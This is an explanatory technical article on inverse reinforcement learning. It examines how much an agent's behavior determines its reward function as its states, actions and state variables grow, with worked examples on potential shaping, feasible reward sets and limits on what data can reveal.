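# How Far Behavior Can Identify an AI System's Goals as Its Options Grow

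## Inferring a goal from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior, whether the agent is a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists study much the same problem and call it revealed preference, and control engineers call it inverse optimal control. In all three fields, many different goals usually fit the same behavior. Whether this difficulty gets worse as the agent's options grow depends on what the observer counts.

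A diner picks one dish from a menu of m, and an observer assumes that the diner has a strict ranking of all the dishes and picks the top one. There are m! possible rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). The pick shows only which dish ranks first, so (m − 1)! rankings remain possible. With ten dishes, that is 362,880 of 3,628,800 rankings, or a tenth. With twenty dishes, it is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ rankings, which is far more but only a twentieth of the total.

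Observing more choices rules out more rankings. If the observer offers the ten dishes two at a time, each choice has two possible outcomes, so 21 choices can separate at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, and identifying a single ranking takes at least 22. Even this assumes that a full ranking exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who prefers A among five objects and so never has to make up her mind about the other four. Her choice is consistent with 24 full rankings, but she may not hold any of them.

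### States, actions and rewards

Most behavior is a sequence in which each choice changes what comes next. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) draws the line between two research fields here: work on preference elicitation mostly treats single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning treats sequences of them. Sequences need some vocabulary. An *environment* consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probabilities of what follows each action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* f assigns a number to each state and action, though some authors attach the number to the state alone. The agent maximizes the expected value of

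f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) + …

where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The *value function* V(s) is the expected sum from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the agent begins with action a, so it equals f(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Suppose a robot is in either a hall or a dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the hall and 0 for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in the hall forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the dock, leaving at once is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1.

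A *strictly optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest Q, so this robot always leaves the dock and always stays in the hall. A *soft-optimal* agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive its rule by adding a bonus to the reward: λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy is then

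π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where Q now includes the future bonuses and the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. A large λ flattens the choice. As λ goes to 0 the agent becomes strictly optimal. The table gives four reward functions for the robot and, for λ = 1, the behavior of a soft-optimal robot under each.

| Reward function | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Stay at dock | Leave dock | How often the robot stays in the hall | How often it leaves the dock |
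|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84% | 67% |
| Double hall bonus | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 84% |
| Dock penalty | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 71% | 71% |
| Adjusted hall bonus | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 84% | 67% |

A strictly optimal robot behaves identically under all four. Its behavior reveals which action is best in each state and nothing about the margin, so an observer cannot tell a robot with something to gain in the hall from one with something to lose at the dock. The soft-optimal robot's mistakes are informative. They separate the bonus from the penalty, and a small bonus from a large one, provided the observer knows λ. (Doubling both λ and every reward would leave the frequencies as they were.)

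Economists also arrived at the soft-optimal rule, but from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, and its payoffs include a random shock that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, this agent chooses actions with exactly the soft-optimal frequencies. Observers therefore can't tell from the data whether an agent is randomizing or maximizing payoffs that are partly hidden from them.

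Both rules assume that the agent knows its environment and plans without error, which is plainly not true of people. Their choices can depend on their beliefs as well as their skill at planning. A choice between two pieces of candy may reflect a simple preference, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, choosing a higher education depends on what a person believes it will lead to.

### What unlimited data would settle

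The hall bonus and its adjusted version produce exactly the same frequencies, so more observations of the same kind could not distinguish them. This is a problem of *identification*, which concerns what unlimited data of a given kind would determine, rather than *estimation*, which concerns what a finite amount of data determines and how precisely.

Cao and colleagues treat the two separately. The observer first estimates the policy by dividing the number of times the agent took an action in a state by the number of visits to that state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, this fraction converges on the true probability. For the robot in the hall, the typical error is about four percentage points after 100 visits and under half a point after 10,000. The observer then solves the inverse problem, which is to find the rewards that produce the policy, assuming the policy is known perfectly.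 More visits don't help with this step. Kang points out that if two reward functions give the data the same distribution, no estimator built on those data can distinguish them.

Estimation is almost trivial when an agent is strictly optimal and has a single best action in each state. The robot starts at the dock, leaves, and then stays in the hall, so after two steps the observer knows its whole policy. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is an identification problem, and reducing it requires a different kind of data or an added assumption.

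### From Samuelson to Ng and Russell

The economic work began with Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) recount what followed in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Under Samuelson's test of consistency, a consumer who chooses bundle x when y is affordable should not elsewhere choose y when x is affordable. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to chains of choices, so that, for example, a consumer who chooses x over an affordable y, and y over an affordable z, should not choose z when x is affordable. He also showed that no stronger test of utility maximization exists. Both men assumed the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, which amounts to unlimited data.

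Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and started from a finite list of prices and purchases. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which some utility function fits the list. The theorem also implies that if any utility function fits (other than degenerate ones, such as constant functions), then a continuous, increasing and concave one fits too. So no list of purchases on ordinary linear budgets, however long, can refute the hypothesis that the consumer's utility is concave.

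Control theorists came to the problem separately. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who knows the optimal rule for steering a system can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function that the rule minimizes. Economists then took up dynamic versions of the problem. Cao and colleagues cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 work, in which he inferred wages from changes in labor demand over time.

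Stuart Russell brought the question to machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), which described the problem as ill-posed. Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterized the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and identified the large size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as the key issue. A constant reward, for instance, makes every policy optimal and so fits any behavior. Two of their three algorithms assume a fully known policy, and the third moves from unlimited to finite data, as Afriat had, by using a finite set of observed trajectories. To choose among the rewards that fit, they preferred the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. They presented this as a heuristic, and the behavior gives no evidence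 that the agent's real reward has that property.

### Four meanings of growth

The *feasible set*, which Ng and Russell described, contains all reward functions that would produce the observed behavior under the assumed choice rule. This set can grow with the agent's options in at least four senses, and it can grow in one sense without growing in another.

One is the number of *free dimensions*, the independent directions in which the reward can change while behavior stays the same. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers. A soft-optimal policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, since the k probabilities must sum to one. Cao and colleagues subtract n(k − 1) from nk and get n free dimensions, one per state. The robot has two states, so it has two free dimensions. Under the strictly optimal rule, small changes are free in all nk directions.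 For example, adding 0.1 to any of the four numbers in the hall-bonus row doesn't change what the robot does.

The feasible set's share of all reward functions measures how far the reward can move in each direction, which a count of directions does not. A share requires a finite total, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) provides by limiting every reward to a range between a minimum and a maximum. The allowed reward functions then form a box, and those that make a given policy optimal form a polytope inside it, a flat-sided solid with a definite volume. There are kⁿ policies that pick one action in each state, and almost every reward function with a separate number for each state and action makes exactly one of them optimal. The kⁿ feasible sets therefore divide the box among them, and their average share is 1/kⁿ, or a quarter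 for the robot. This measure isn't useful for soft-optimal agents, because their feasible sets have fewer dimensions than the box and so always have zero volume.

An observer may care instead about the *number of distinguishable classes*, meaning how many groups of reward functions the data can tell apart. A pick from the menu places a ranking in one of m classes, one for each possible pick, and the strictly optimal robot's behavior places almost all reward functions in one of four. More classes help the observer, even when each class also has more members, as happens when the menu goes from ten dishes to twenty. There is a limit to how finely behavior can separate reward functions. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. State rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent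 because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 only changes the units, so the observer loses nothing by failing to separate them.

The remaining measure, and the one with practical consequences, is the *loss* from acting on the wrong member of the feasible set. Suppose the true reward is the hall bonus and the observer settles on the dock penalty. A second, strictly optimal robot that maximizes the dock penalty will leave the dock and stay in the hall, as the true reward requires, so the loss is zero. Now a door opens from the dock to a yard, where every step earns 0 under either reward. Under the dock penalty the yard is as good as the hall, so the second robot may go there and stay. It would then earn 0 under the true reward when it could have earned 9. Economists call the general point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy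 changes, so a model fitted to the old rules fails just when a government wants to use it. Cao and colleagues seek the specific reward an agent faces for this reason, because any member of the feasible set will reproduce the old behavior, but predicting behavior in a changed environment requires the right one.

### Three ways to add options

"More options" is also ambiguous. It can mean more actions in each state, more states, or more variables that describe the state, such as whether a door is open or how much charge a battery holds. The table starts from an environment with ten states and four actions and makes one addition at a time.

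| Environment | States | Actions per state | Free dimensions (soft-optimal agent) | Average share of all rewards (strictly optimal agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| One more action in every state | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 9,765,625 |
| One more state | 11 | 4 | 11 | 1 in 4,194,304 |
| One more yes/no variable | 20 | 4 | 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

Adding an action adds ten unknown rewards and ten observable probabilities, so the number of free dimensions doesn't change. Adding a state adds one free dimension. Adding a yes/no variable splits every existing state into two, which doubles both the number of states and the number of free dimensions. Ten such variables alone describe 1,024 states, and twenty describe more than a million. The share falls in every row, and it falls fastest where the number of free dimensions rises fastest.

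The loss does not track either column. A state that the second robot never enters adds a free dimension but does not increase the loss, while the single door to the yard raised the loss from 0 to 9.

The doubling also assumes that any table of numbers could be the agent's reward function. If the observer has reason to think that the reward depends only on one yes/no variable, the reward function contains two unknown numbers, however many states the environment has.

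## Reward functions that fit a fully known policy

Suppose an observer knows one environment's n states, k actions per state and all its transition probabilities, as well as the agent's discount factor and exact policy. The observer can then write formulas for every reward function that fits the policy. These formulas show what remains uncertain about the reward and how fast that uncertainty grows.

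### What a soft-optimal policy leaves open

Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A soft-optimal agent's value function is λ times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of its choice rule:

V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Taking logarithms of the choice rule therefore gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The observer knows the left side, which measures how far each action falls short of the value of the state. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a rearrangement gives the reward:

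f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Every reward function that produces the policy has this form, with its own value function as V. The observer doesn't know V, and the first theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy doesn't constrain it. For any n numbers v(s), one for each state, replacing V with v in the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the policy π and has v as its value function.

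The proof starts by substituting the new reward, which makes f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) equal to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating, summing over the actions and taking λ times the logarithm gives v(s), because the policy's action probabilities in each state sum to one. So v solves the equation that defines the value function. It is also the only solution. If two solutions differed by d in the state where they differ most, the equation would require d ≤ γd, so d must be zero because γ is below 1.

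These n arbitrary numbers are the n free dimensions counted earlier, so adding states increases the count but adding actions doesn't. One dimension is harmless, since raising v by c in every state adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward. An example below shows that the other n − 1 are not.

Kang credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the free part of the reward can be any bounded function of the state and so has infinitely many dimensions. A deadline also adds free dimensions if the reward may change from step to step. An agent that acts for H steps then has a separate v for each step, which makes nH free dimensions even when the observer knows the reward for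 the final state.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the standard practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in those units, because the scale of the rewards is undetermined when λ is unknown. They also single out the simplest member of the feasible set, obtained by setting v to zero everywhere. This leaves f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s), so the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward function that fits. Because the terms containing γ and T drop out, this reward fits under every discount factor and all transition probabilities. An agent that plans decades ahead can therefore have the same policy as one that considers only the current step.

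### The journey and the destination

This example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The agent moves with probability 0.8 in A and stays with probability 0.8 in B. The table shows the formula's results for two choices of v, each written as (v(A), v(B)).

| Action | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 2) |
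|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from A | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Move from B | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |

With v = (0, 0), the two states are equally valuable, and the agent prefers to move from A because the immediate reward for moving is 1.39 higher than for staying. With v = (0, 2), the immediate reward for moving from A is 0.41 lower than for staying, but the agent still prefers to move because B is worth 2 more than A, or 1.8 after discounting. In B, moving has the higher immediate reward, but the agent mostly stays because moving would take it back to A. In both states, the two reward functions rank the actions' immediate rewards in opposite order, but they produce the same four probabilities.

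These rankings depend only on the gap v(B) − v(A). In each state, the immediate reward for the agent's usual action exceeds the reward for the other action by 1.39 − 0.9 × gap, so the order flips when the gap passes 1.54. We can't tell from the policy whether the gap is above or below 1.54. Cao and colleagues trace the whole problem to the way a policy mixes an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to. They also point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods, including the popular maximum entropy family, implicitly treat v as constant. In this example, those methods would always assign the higher immediate reward to the agent's usual action.

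The two rewards can predict different behavior when the discount factor or the environment changes. Suppose γ falls to 0, so the agent stops caring about the future, but its rewards stay the same. It still moves from A 80% of the time under the journey reward, but only 40% of the time under the destination reward. This is why policies from several environments can separate such explanations, as a later section discusses.

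### Potential shaping

Any two members of the feasible set differ by a term of the form v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′). Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this change in 1999 under the name *potential shaping*, as a way to give a learning program hints without changing what it should eventually do. They wrote it for rewards on transitions, as F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Setting Φ = −v and averaging over the next state gives the form above.

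Shaping leaves the policy unchanged because it only moves reward along the agent's path. In each state s, it adds v(s) to the reward and subtracts γv(s′), where s′ is the next state. On the next step it adds v(s′), which discounting reduces to γv(s′), cancelling the earlier subtraction. Over the whole path, every term cancels except v at the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Shaping therefore raises Q by v(s) for every action in state s, which changes neither which actions are best nor the soft-optimal probabilities.

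Because of this cancellation, choosing the wrong reward need not change how policies compare. Suppose the two-state agent starts at A and can either stay there forever or move to B and stay there. The journey reward gives these plans total values of −16.09 and −2.23. The destination reward gives the same totals, although it assigns different values to nearly every step. (If v(A) were not zero, both totals would shift by v(A) and their difference would stay the same.) Van der Laan and colleagues build their method on this fact. An analyst can use the logarithm of the policy in place of the unknown reward and still correctly compute how much better one policy is than another, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

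For a soft-optimal agent, acting on the wrong member of the feasible set causes no loss in the original environment, however many free dimensions the set has. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that all rewards that share a soft-optimal policy rank all policies in the same order. An observer who only wants a robot to do the same job in the same place can therefore use any of these rewards.

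An observer who wants the reward itself needs n more facts, one for each state. Economists usually get them by assuming that one action in every state has a known reward. Kang's example is John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, in which the known quantity is the cost of replacing an engine. The formula for that action then has only V as an unknown, which gives n linear equations in n unknowns. These have exactly one solution, and it determines all the other rewards.

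Kang rightly stresses that this assumption is a normalization, meaning that it doesn't restrict which policies the model can fit. For the same reason, the data can never show that the assumption is wrong. In the two-state example, if staying earns 0 in both states, moving earns 13.86 from A and −13.86 from B. If moving earns 0 in both states, staying earns −0.73 in A and 0.73 in B. Both reward functions fit the policy equally well, but the apparent motive is 19 times as large in the first. Rust's anchor had some support from outside the model because engine prices are on record. For most human choices, though, it's hard to name an action whose reward is known in advance.

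An observer who has no anchor but must still apply a reward in a new setting needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts existing methods into those that pick one feasible reward arbitrarily, those that guard against the worst feasible reward, and those that average over the feasible rewards using a prior distribution. All three approaches add information that the policy does not contain.

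### Rewards that depend on the outcome

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action, but many goals depend on what happens next. A basketball player, for example, wants the ball to go in and cares much less about the act of throwing. A reward function F(s, a, s′) assigns a number to every transition, so it has n²k values instead of nk.

The agent's choices depend on these numbers only through their average for each state and action, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Skalse and Abate call a change to the rewards that preserves these averages, and so leaves the agent's behavior the same, *S′-redistribution*. Suppose a player's shots go in 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss averages 0.9 per shot, as does a reward of 0 for a hit and 9 for a miss. A player who wants to miss would therefore take the same shots as one who wants to score. S′-redistribution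 also lets the observer assign any reward to transitions that never happen.

Skalse and Abate prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a transition reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They find the same for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which applies the exponential rule to the ordinary Q, without future entropy bonuses. The size of the ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on whether Q includes a bonus for the agent's future randomness.

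A count of free dimensions follows from the theorem. Each of the nk pairs of state and action has n transition rewards and one average, so redistribution leaves n − 1 free numbers per pair, or nk(n − 1) in all. Shaping adds n. No change other than zero belongs to both groups (a shaping that leaves every average alone must have v = 0 when γ is below 1), so the two add up to

nk(n − 1) + n = n²k − n(k − 1).

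With 100 states and 4 actions, 39,700 of the reward function's 40,000 dimensions are free. The policy fixes the other 300, the same number it fixed when the reward function had only 400 dimensions.

The rule that extra actions add no ambiguity does not hold here. A new action in every state adds n² unknown rewards but only n new probabilities, which leaves n(n − 1) more free dimensions, or 9,900 in the example.

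How much this matters is debatable. Cao and colleagues note that transition rewards add no generality in a fixed environment, because an observer can always replace F with its average. Skalse and Abate reply, in effect, that this average depends on the transition probabilities. Both are right. While the player's accuracy stays at 90%, the extra 39,600 dimensions make no difference to the player's behavior. Once practice raises accuracy to 100%, the player who wants to score gets a reward of 1 per shot and the player who wants to miss gets 0. An observer who kept only the average of 0.9 can't predict what either will do.

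### What a strictly optimal policy leaves open

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turns a strictly optimal agent's policy into a list of inequalities that the reward must satisfy. It treats the reward as a number R(s) for each of the n states. Let P_π be the n × n table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a the corresponding table when it takes action a in every state.

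The lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the result from the definition of an optimal action. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so an action can only be better by leading to better states. The policy is optimal exactly when P_π V ≥ P_a V in every state and for every action a. The values satisfy V = R + γP_π V, which means V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting gives

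(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Excluding the cases where a is the action the policy already takes, there are n(k − 1) of these inequalities, each linear in the n unknown rewards. In the two-state environment, an agent that always moves from A and always stays in B gives two inequalities, and both reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer learns only that the agent prefers B or is indifferent between the two states.

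Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with rewards on states and actions and describe the feasible set directly, without inequalities to solve. They state it for a fixed number of steps. With discounting, the same description is

f(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − δ(s, a),

where v is again any function of the state, and δ(s, a) is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. It is zero for actions that the agent takes, and for all others it can be any number that isn't negative.

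This is the soft-optimal formula with −δ(s, a) in place of λ log π(a|s). A soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, and the frequencies reveal the size of every shortfall, whereas a strictly optimal agent reveals only which shortfalls are zero. If the agent uses only one action in each state, the observer doesn't know the n values of v or the n(k − 1) shortfalls of the unused actions. That makes nk unknowns for nk rewards, so the reward functions that fit the policy can vary in all nk dimensions.

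Ties between optimal actions reduce the number of free dimensions. If the observer can assume that the agent uses every optimal action at least occasionally, then two actions used in the same state must both have shortfalls of exactly zero, which removes one free dimension. Metelli and colleagues point out that the proportions in which the agent mixes them carry no information. The count for the strictly optimal case falls to the n dimensions of shaping, matching the soft-optimal case, only if the agent uses all k actions in all n states and so has no preference among them.

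Unlike the unknown v, the unknown shortfalls also matter in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, except with a single state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. In the two-state example, set v to zero, so that moving from A and staying in B earn nothing. In one feasible reward, staying in A earns −1 and moving from B earns −10. In another, these two values are swapped. The optimal policy is the same. Suppose a fault limits a second robot, starting at A, to either staying forever or moving at every step. Under the first reward, staying is worth −10 and moving −47.4. Under the second, staying is worth −100 and moving −4.7. An observer who assumed the wrong one of these rewards would choose the much worse policy.

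### Every dimension free, and almost everything ruled out

The feasible set of a strictly optimal policy is a cone, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward. When the policy uses a single action in each state, the cone has all nk dimensions.

Each of the kⁿ policies that pick a single action per state has a cone of rewards for which it is optimal. These cones cover the whole space of rewards because at least one such policy is always optimal. They overlap only at rewards that create a tie between actions in some state, and those rewards take up no volume. The average cone therefore takes up k⁻ⁿ of the space. This follows from standard results about optimal policies and holds for any transition probabilities.

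It is easier to see why by looking at Q. Within a state, the policy only reports which of k numbers is largest. If all orders are equally likely, each action comes first in 1/k of cases, and with n states a given combination of winners has a share of exactly k⁻ⁿ. Converting Q back into rewards stretches some of these regions more than others, so the shares of reward space are equal only on average. For the two-state environment the angles between the flat sides of each cone give the exact shares of a ball centered on the zero reward:

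| Policy | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|
| Move from A, stay in B | 33.6% |
| Stay in A, move from B | 33.6% |
| Move from both | 30.4% |
| Stay in both | 2.4% |

Staying in both states is rarely optimal because an agent that stays collects the same reward forever. Unless the two staying rewards are nearly equal, the agent does better by moving once and settling in the better state. An observer therefore learns much more from seeing the policy of staying in both states than from seeing any other policy. If rewards depend only on the state, each of the two policies that settle in one state is optimal for half of the reward space, and the other two are optimal only when R(A) = R(B).

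With 100 states and 4 actions, the average share of reward functions that fit a policy is 4⁻¹⁰⁰, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The observer is still far from finding the reward, which can vary in all 400 dimensions. The share is so small because shares multiply across dimensions. A box that kept 71% of the allowed range in each of 400 directions would have the same share, since 0.707⁴⁰⁰ is also about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. In general, the equivalent range per direction is k^(−1/k), where k is the number of actions. It doesn't depend on the number of states, so adding states shrinks the share without telling the observer more about a typical reward. Adding actions leaves the observer slightly worse informed, as the equivalent range rises from 69% with three actions to 79% with ten.

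Counting information gives the same result. A policy that picks one of 4 actions in each of 100 states contains 200 bits, two for each choice. That is half a bit for each of the 400 unknown rewards, and learning whether a number is positive or negative takes one bit. The exact probabilities of a soft-optimal agent are 300 real numbers, and knowing them completely removes 300 of the 400 dimensions along which the rewards could vary.

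### How the counts grow

The table lists the counts. The soft-optimal rows follow from the theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate. The strictly optimal rows follow from the description that Metelli and colleagues use and from the division of reward space into kⁿ cones. The last three columns show how each count changes when the environment grows in only one way.

| Agent and reward | Count | n = 100, k = 4 | One more action in every state | One more state | One more yes/no variable |
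|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, reward on states and actions: free dimensions | n | 100 of 400 | No change | Adds 1 | Doubles |
| Soft-optimal, reward on transitions: free dimensions | n²k − n(k − 1) | 39,700 of 40,000 | Adds n(n − 1) | Adds 2nk + 1 | Roughly quadruples |
| Strictly optimal, reward on states and actions: free dimensions | nk | 400 of 400 | Adds n | Adds k | Doubles |
| Strictly optimal, reward on states and actions: average share | k⁻ⁿ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | Multiplies by (k/(k + 1))ⁿ | Divides by k | Squares the share |

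The number of states, n, grows exponentially with the number of variables, since d yes/no variables give 2^d states. With ten variables and four actions, a soft-optimal agent's policy leaves 1,024 of the reward function's 4,096 dimensions free if the reward depends on states and actions. If the reward depends on transitions, the policy determines only 3,072 of 4,194,304 dimensions and leaves 4,191,232 free. For a strictly optimal agent with the same variables and actions, the average share of reward functions that fit a policy falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷.

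For a soft-optimal agent with rewards on states and actions, n of the nk reward dimensions are free. This proportion, 1/k, stays the same as state variables are added, even though the number of free dimensions grows. With rewards on transitions, the proportion approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

### Reward functions with fewer unknowns

The ambiguity may stop growing or vanish if the observer can justify a narrower class of reward functions.

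Suppose the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, staying and moving must then have equal immediate rewards in each state, which happens only when v(B) − v(A) is 1.54. The reward is therefore 1.54 higher per step in B than in A, and both rewards are known except for a shared constant. Unlike the anchor-action assumption, this one can conflict with the policy. If the agent stayed in B 70% of the time instead of 80%, its behavior in B would require a different value of v(B) − v(A) than its behavior in A, and no state-only reward would fit.

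Kang's general condition is that actions in the environment must lead to sufficiently different next states. Precisely, a state reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function v of the state, the expected next value of v depends on the action in at least one state. That constant is then the only free dimension, however many states there are.

Exogenous variables, the parts of the state that the agent can't influence, break the condition. Let v depend only on the weather. Tomorrow's expected v is then the same whatever the agent does today, so the observer can add a reward or penalty for rain without changing the policy. The behavior of an agent that can't affect the rain therefore doesn't show whether it likes rain. Carrying an umbrella shows that it dislikes getting wet in the rain, not that it dislikes rain itself. With e exogenous yes/no variables,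 there are at least 2^e free dimensions, even for rewards that depend only on the state, so the exponential growth returns, but only in the number of variables that the agent can't influence.

Another common restriction is to express the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed, distance from other cars and fuel use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show, for agents that act for a fixed number of steps, that the policy fails to determine a combination of weights exactly when the reward it describes amounts to potential shaping along the paths the agent can take. The number of undetermined dimensions therefore can't exceed the number of features, and it is often zero. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the shaping rewards fill 100 of 400 dimensions, so 20 features chosen without regard to shaping would normally have no nonzero combination that is a shaping reward.

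Features that people choose by hand are sometimes potential shaping terms. For example, a natural way to measure a robot's progress toward its charger is to take the distance before each step and subtract the discounted distance after it. This is exactly potential shaping, so the robot would drive the same way whether the feature's weight were zero, a thousand or negative.

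## Behavior seen only in part, and the data needed

Observers rarely know an agent's whole policy. They usually have recordings of some runs, each covering only some of the states. The missing behavior enlarges the feasible set of rewards. Even when the recorded behavior is informative, the observer may need an enormous amount of data to work out which rewards fit it.

### States the agent never visits

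If an agent never visits a state, its choices there can't constrain the rewards there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this precise for soft-optimal agents, in both finite and continuous environments. An observer who only watches runs from a given start, however many, can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by changes on a *null set*, a collection of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of encountering.

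Soft-optimal agents take every action sometimes, so in a given environment they all have the same null sets, whatever their goals. In a finite environment, these are the states that no sequence of actions can reach, such as a room behind a locked door. Each unreachable state adds k free dimensions instead of one, because the observer can't learn how the rewards of the k actions there compare. In a continuous environment, single points are null sets too. A reward of a million for stopping exactly two meters from a wall wouldn't change a soft-optimal robot's behavior, since the probability of stopping at exactly that distance is zero.

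A strictly optimal agent also avoids many states that it could reach. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that a reward fits such an agent exactly when the agent's actions are best in the states it visits, no matter how it would act elsewhere. The rewards elsewhere can be arbitrarily low, but not so high that the agent would have done better by going there.

### Ten choices out of 1,023

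If an agent chooses between two branches ten times, its decision tree has 1,024 possible outcomes and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points, but each run passes through only ten of those points. An eleventh level would roughly double the number of decision points but add only one to each run.

If nothing in the tree is random, a strictly optimal agent with no ties takes the same path every time, so the first run shows ten choices and later runs add nothing. The observer learns that no other outcome has a higher total reward than the one the agent reached. If we draw the rewards at random without favoring any branch, 1 in 1,024 reward functions fits this path. Seeing the full policy would reduce that share to 2⁻¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, but the observer can only see the other 1,013 choices by starting the agent elsewhere in the tree.

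A soft-optimal agent eventually visits every branch. Suppose λ is 1 and, at every decision point, one branch earns 2.2 and the other earns 0, so the agent takes the better branch 90% of the time. It follows the best path in 35% of runs. It reaches the rarest decision point only after nine bad choices in a row, which happens once in a billion runs. On average, the observer has seen 287 of the 1,023 decision points after a thousand runs and 914 after a million.

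Estimating the reward gap at a decision point requires repeated visits, because the estimate depends on how often the agent takes each branch. For a gap of 2.2, the estimate is typically off by about 0.33 after 100 visits. Reaching the rarest decision point 100 times would take about 100 billion runs.

These figures assume that every decision point has its own unknown rewards. If the observer can instead assume that the better branch always earns the same unknown amount, every choice helps to estimate that amount. The 10,000 choices in a thousand runs then bring the typical error down to 0.03. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of runs, even if the agent rarely visits some states. But they count an error only to the extent that it affects the agent's behavior,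 so the estimated weight of a feature that matters only on rare branches can still be far off.

### Where the unused actions lead

An observer who can see the whole tree knows where every branch leads, but one who has only recordings may have no idea what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Lazzati and colleagues deal with this by bounding the feasible set. An inner set contains the rewards that fit whatever the unseen actions do, and an outer set contains the rewards that fit for at least one possible outcome of those actions. They prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data.

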